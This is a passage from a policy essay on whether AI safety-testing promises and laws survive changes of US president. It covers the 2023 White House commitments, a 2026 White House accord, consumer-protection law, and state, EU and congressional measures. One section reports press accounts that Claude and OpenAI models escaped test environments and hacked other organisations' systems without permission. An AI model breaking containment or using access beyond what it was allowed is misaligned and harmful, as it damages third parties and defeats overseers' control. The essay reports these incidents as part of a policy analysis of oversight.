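Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House document, and applied them to all 16 companies, which required 480 decisions. For each one, they searched blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and other material the company had published by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 cases (75.6 per cent), and the whole team discussed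 the rest until it reached a decision.

Companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent, Nvidia 50 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, 13 per cent.

The results for testing and for sharing information were uneven:

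| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming that covers all the named risks | 2 |
| Sharing information with government | 2 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

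Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified on the first two points. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Joining it was easy, and the researchers couldn't tell whether members shared any information about risks there.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one can be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8 per cent.

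A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments required publication. A company with a strict but secret programme against insider threats would have scored the same as a company with none. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company had met each of the indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

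Other scores are generous. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Among the eight that did, it was 84 per cent. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the promises' wording was too vague to support a stricter standard.

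It is also hard to tell whether the promise changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, although both had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, summarised in the study, also leaves the promise's effect unclear. Its reporter asked the first seven companies what they had done in the year since they signed, and six answered. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information.

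The biggest gap in the evidence on durability is that it stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it covers only how companies behaved under the government that had asked for the promises. The researchers have published their scores with reasons and references, so someone could apply the same 30 indicators to 2025 and 2026 to see whether compliance fell.

### What companies did after Biden left

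The record has improved since then on one indicator, sharing information with government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points on it through their testing agreements. Google and Microsoft have now signed agreements with CAISI and would presumably qualify by the same standard, raising the total from two companies to four.

The 2023 commitments probably contributed little to this. The companies came closer to keeping a promise to Biden because Trump wanted something similar for his own reasons.

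Events in 2026 also exposed a weakness in the companies' promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The companies were still testing their models, and the damage happened during those tests. In 2023 they had promised to look for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft, but none of the eight commitments was aimed at containing a model during testing.

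Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One of the 2023 promises was to empower trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had found too little evidence from OpenAI on this indicator and four others.

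### Promises to several governments at once

At a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would test for them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

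This promise was more precise than most of those from 2023 because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether the document existed. By February 2025, Sunak had lost power in Britain, South Korea's National Assembly had impeached Yoon, and Trump had replaced Biden. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon still published frameworks that month, while xAI released only a draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had already written frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul promise did not prompt theirs.

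The companies made the promise to several governments, so one election could not remove every official who remembered it. But no single government was responsible for following it up, and each company chose its own limits and could rewrite them. Industry did some of the follow-up. Wang and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published technical reports on how to put such frameworks into practice. Its six members were also the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments.

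### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All these companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to make those commitments, did not sign the 2026 accord.

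The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of it, each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
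2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors review them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Suppose a model under test at one of the six companies reaches the internet and starts probing a hospital's network. The controls should detect this and cut the connection. If they fail, the internal team should find out why, the outside auditor should notice if the repair doesn't work, and the directors should hear about it from people who don't report to the managers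 responsible.

Financial audits, however, work largely because of the law. Listed companies have to follow common standards and publish their auditors' opinions, and executives who falsify accounts can go to prison. The AI companies have no common standard yet, though they agreed to meet regularly to write one. Each company chooses its own auditor. The four layers don't require a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public, although the signatories said the layers would give the public confidence.

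The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but unlike a constitution, it can't be enforced in court. If a company broke the accord and was found out, it would face only criticism.

According to the Associated Press, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials like these can ask a company questions, but the accord gives them no power to demand answers, and they are likely to leave when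 Trump does.

The White House announced Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the day of the signing. The order does not affect testing.

The signatories and their allies disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion". Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Cato Institute had criticised Biden's order but was friendlier to this approach. Its analyst Juan Londoño called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thought it left other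 questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

### The two texts compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the company | Internal red-teaming | Monitoring of abilities and alignment |
| Work by outsiders | Red-teaming of models | Assessment of whether the company's controls work |
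| Timing | Safety before public release | During training and deployment |
| Named risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber abilities, autonomous control, risks to society, national security | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended hacking |
| Reports to government | Information on dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | None in the four layers |
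| Reports to the public | Abilities, limits and safety tests | None in the four layers |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| How long it lasts | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end date |

The role of outsiders has changed most. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders attack their models. Under the 2026 accord, an auditor must check whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to block nine out of ten requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works. A red-teamer would focus on the requests that get through. The accord lets a company hire an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so a company could still arrange for outsiders to attack its model.

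The 2026 text identifies more clearly who is responsible. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than its predecessor. It is fairly easy to find out whether a company's board has a safety committee, and the company could name its auditor without revealing secrets, but a reader can't check whether it has "advanced" safety research. The accord is no better on the other two recommendations. Nvidia and Anthropic signed the same text, although Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and Anthropic from models. The companies also dropped the promise to publish their safety tests, which was the kind outsiders could check most directly.

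The accord's last lines could help it outlive Trump's presidency. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. The 2023 companies had promised to continue only until regulation arrived. The 2026 signatories also addressed customers and the public, not just the president, so their promise will still have an audience after he leaves office in January 2029. But the executives who signed could be replaced too, and their successors could decide that the four layers are too expensive.

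### Whether consumer-protection law can punish a broken promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

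The FTC has often used this power against false promises that no law required companies to make. Snapchat, for example, did not have to say how long messages lasted, but it told users that their messages would disappear, even though recipients had simple ways to save them. It settled with the FTC over the claim in 2014.

How well the FTC could enforce a promise about AI safety depends on how specific the promise is. Suppose one of the six companies told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had. That statement would be specific and false, and a hospital choosing between two models might well have relied on it. The FTC would have a much harder case if the company had hired an auditor and promised "robust" controls, but its model broke into someone's network anyway. The company's lawyers would argue that "robust" is an opinion, not a fact.

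The company might also argue that it made its promise to the president, not to consumers. Nike tried a similar defence after Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued it over public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike said it was taking part in a political debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. The AI company's argument would be even weaker for the 2026 accord, because the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers confidence.

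An FTC investigation would add a checker with legal powers, which both sets of White House promises lack. The commission can demand documents from a company and question its staff under oath. The threat of punishment is limited, though, because a company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually has to accept an order about its future conduct but pays no fine. Large penalties come later, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

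Consumer law also does little to stop a company from openly abandoning a promise. It applies when a company says one thing and does another, so a developer that announced it would no longer use outside auditors would not be deceiving anyone from then on. Because liability depends on what a company has said, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep promises vague or advise against making them. A company that never mentioned an auditor would be safer from the FTC than one that promised an auditor and hired a poor one.

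The FTC is also less independent of the president than its legal design suggests. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, and in his AI Action Plan that July he called for a review of investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. A commission under such instructions seems unlikely to sue a company over an accord the president has praised. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws against deceptive business practices, and in many states customers can sue as well. Voters elect most attorneys general separately from the president, so they could pursue a company over a promise to the White House even after the president who received it had left office.

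## Whether a statute would make testing last longer

A state attorney general could use consumer law to punish a company for lying about its safety tests, but not to make it run any. Only a legislature can require every developer to run safety tests. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that making all companies accept them would take legislation.

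### The argument and its premises

The case for a statute rests on three premises:

1. Governments need to keep testing frontier models whoever is in power.
2. A president can drop a directive at will, and a company can drop a promise.
3. A statute is harder to undo.

If all three are true, testing belongs in a statute.

The best objection to the first premise is that, in a democracy, voters who want less regulation should be able to get it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump won. But a testing statute would only prevent a president from ending the tests alone. Voters could still elect a Congress that repealed it by an ordinary vote.

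Critics can reply to the second premise that a measure may still last for years even if a president can drop it. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of executive orders, federal agencies still have to test their own high-impact AI, and more companies share models with CAISI now than under Biden. But these testing arrangements lasted because Trump's officials or the companies found them useful, and either side can change its mind. A developer is most likely to withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it has a model that it expects to do badly in testing.

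The third premise is true of formal repeal, which takes a new act of Congress. Critics can answer that laws last because they passed with broad support, so a testing law that passed by a few votes might not last as long. A president can also decline to enforce a law that Congress has not repealed.

### The TikTok law

Trump did this with a law on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act with large majorities from both parties, and Biden signed it. The act prohibited American app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user who got or updated the app through them. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The Supreme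 Court upheld the act unanimously two days before the deadline.

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act for 75 days. The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump didn't certify this, but he extended the pause four more times during 2025, and nobody stopped him. Only the attorney general could seek the penalties, and judges rarely review a decision not to enforce a law.

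The act still had more effect than a revoked order would have. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be punished. They had reason to be careful, since the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept a stake just under the act's 20 per cent limit. Critics questioned whether ByteDance's continuing link to the recommendation algorithm was lawful, but Congress had left it to the president to decide whether a sale satisfied the act.

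So the third premise holds in a weaker form. A president can suspend a statute in practice, but companies are still legally bound by it and have to consider that the next president might enforce it.

Delayed enforcement is a bigger problem for AI testing than for TikTok. ByteDance could complete a sale a year late, but developers cannot do pre-release testing after a model is released. A testing law therefore needs more than one enforcer. Congress could, for instance, let state attorneys general sue, or require developers to publish a summary of their tests so that outsiders would notice if the tests stopped.

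### Tests that go out of date

Another objection is that a lasting law may preserve the wrong test. Suppose Congress had copied Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a statute in 2023, along with a fixed set of tasks. If a developer then used a tenth of that computing power to train a model as capable as one at the threshold, the new model would be exempt. Tasks written to test whether a chatbot could explain a cyberattack would also reveal little about an agent that can carry one out. Congress may take years to amend a law, even though officials can replace a benchmark in weeks.

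Supporters reply that Congress can set the duty in law and leave the method to an agency. Senators negotiating a bill in September 2026 considered this approach, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. What counts as reasonable could change as models and tests improved, without a new vote in Congress.

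Congress can also define the models by what they can do. A bill text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition should stay useful longer than a computing threshold, but a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered until someone has tested it.

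Leaving the method to an agency brings back part of the original problem, though, because an official who disliked testing could approve a trivial test and still comply with the statute. If the method were in a binding rule, the agency would at least have to justify weakening it, whereas a president can cancel an order without giving a reason. Congress could limit the risk further by putting the parts that change slowly in the statute, such as the main dangers to test for, how early the testers get the model and what they must publish. The agency should set the tasks and scores, which change quickly.

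### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any single senator can defeat such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, did so. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to:

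- give the board access to a new frontier model at least 45 days before its release
- put safety plans in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

Unlike the 30-day review in Trump's EO 14409, this access would have been compulsory. But the bill was less strict in one respect than Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act, which would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (PolicyRisk, 2026).

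Warner said he had pared the new bill down as far as possible because Congress had to get safety right first. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of profit. Another reason for the bill was predictability, since companies could plan for a fixed 45-day review more easily than for a sudden export ban. In August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues had complained that the administration's treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI was unpredictable (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

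Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the US competes with China. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 give some support to his objection about power. But a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

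The Senate never voted on the bill, so Cruz's objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. On the day he objected, another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called for mandatory pre-deployment testing on national security grounds. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, also a Republican, preferred to begin with rules that the industry set for itself, perhaps with some form of certification. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

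Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By late September they had no agreement. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

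### A legal basis for CAISI

Other lawmakers have focused on CAISI, the body that does the testing. Draft legislation reported by ArcaMax would establish it in statute and require the Commerce Department to appoint a director. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but called the draft's audit requirements "aggressive" and feared that its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets.

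A legal basis would protect CAISI from a commerce secretary who wanted to close it. It would do little for testing by itself, because the draft tasks CAISI with writing guidelines and voluntary standards. A developer could still refuse to hand over a model, and a future Congress could still cut the centre's funding.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that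 provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring proof in court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has reason to fear. It would also put a heavy burden on the government, because officials might have a few weeks of test results for a model that had not yet harmed anyone, and it is hard to prove from a laboratory test that harm is "imminent".

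In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

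Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. This is a fair worry about assessments and audits, which cost a small developer a larger share of its income. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

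Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three leading bills as of early December. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models.

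The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The original bill's duties increased with a developer's size and included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

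Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system that required developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Democratic representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer drafted it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Maloy explained her support in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that developers should be able to show they had "done their homework" before a system went into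 wide use.

| Proposal | Arrangements for testing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | A federal board gets access 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz in September |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Developers show that they took reasonable steps | No agreement when talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations check developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Led by Trahan, without Obernolte |
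| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models, which need approval before release | Introduced by Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models against federal standards | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators work without a licence | Under revision by the company |

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after the accord. It could set that deadline more quickly because no statute was needed, but developers could also ignore it more easily. Congress could make existing voluntary arrangements compulsory until the new standards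 were ready.

Control of Congress won't be enough to pass any of these bills. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, put his party's new total at up to 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, including at least eleven Republicans. McQue (2026) expected stiff opposition from the administration.

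Democratic leaders are competing over AI safety. Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan that would be ready on the first day and support outside evaluation. He also suggested a select committee on AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had already published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

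A testing law therefore looks more likely than it did in September, but it probably still needs Trump's signature. A narrow bill on cyber and biological risks may have the best chance, because Hawley and other Republicans already treat those risks as national security issues.

### Duties under state law

Some developers already have legal duties that no president can revoke. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's revoked order. Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

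Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

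California's law makes a company's own safety policy enforceable in court, which neither set of White House promises did. Its reports are also partly public, whereas those under Biden's order were secret. But the law doesn't require a particular test or access to unreleased models, and a company could respond by writing a vague policy that is easy to follow.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Both laws have a national effect because people in every state can read the tests a company publishes to comply with them.

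State governments change too. California will have a new governor in January 2027. The new governor can't repeal SB 53 alone but could appoint officials who take less interest in it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, is elected separately.

### Duties under European law

The EU AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025 it has required developers who offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the European Union to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's main threshold.

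Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Ropes & Gray contrasted this mandatory system with the voluntary approach in Trump's June order. European law fixes the duty and delegates details such as the computing threshold, which the Commission can update without a new act.

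An American president can't cancel these duties, but they protect Americans only indirectly. A developer could release a model in the United States before doing the work Europe requires, or keep the model out of Europe. European lawmakers can also change the act. In 2026 they postponed its separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

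On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to weaken state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

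A president can't repeal state laws, so the order's task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. There is no federal statute on testing frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The lack of one limits a president's power to stop states from requiring tests, just as it limits his power to require them himself.

In 2023 the Supreme Court weakened the constitutional argument that a state may not regulate business across the country. It upheld a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Free speech may be a better argument against state AI laws. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. California's requirement that developers explain how they judge catastrophic risk is more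 vulnerable to this argument than its requirements to report facts.

The order has had modest results so far. The attorney general created the task force in January 2026, and in March the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard. The order did not deter New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later in December 2025. Californian lawmakers introduced further bills a year later, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

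Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a milder version in their draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three leading bills of December would override stronger state laws.

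Whether a federal statute replaces state laws or adds to them may matter as much for durability as the tests themselves. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce, a president could end compulsory testing across the country by not enforcing it, as Trump suspended the TikTok law. If Congress instead set a federal minimum alongside the state laws, developers would still have to comply with those of California and New York.
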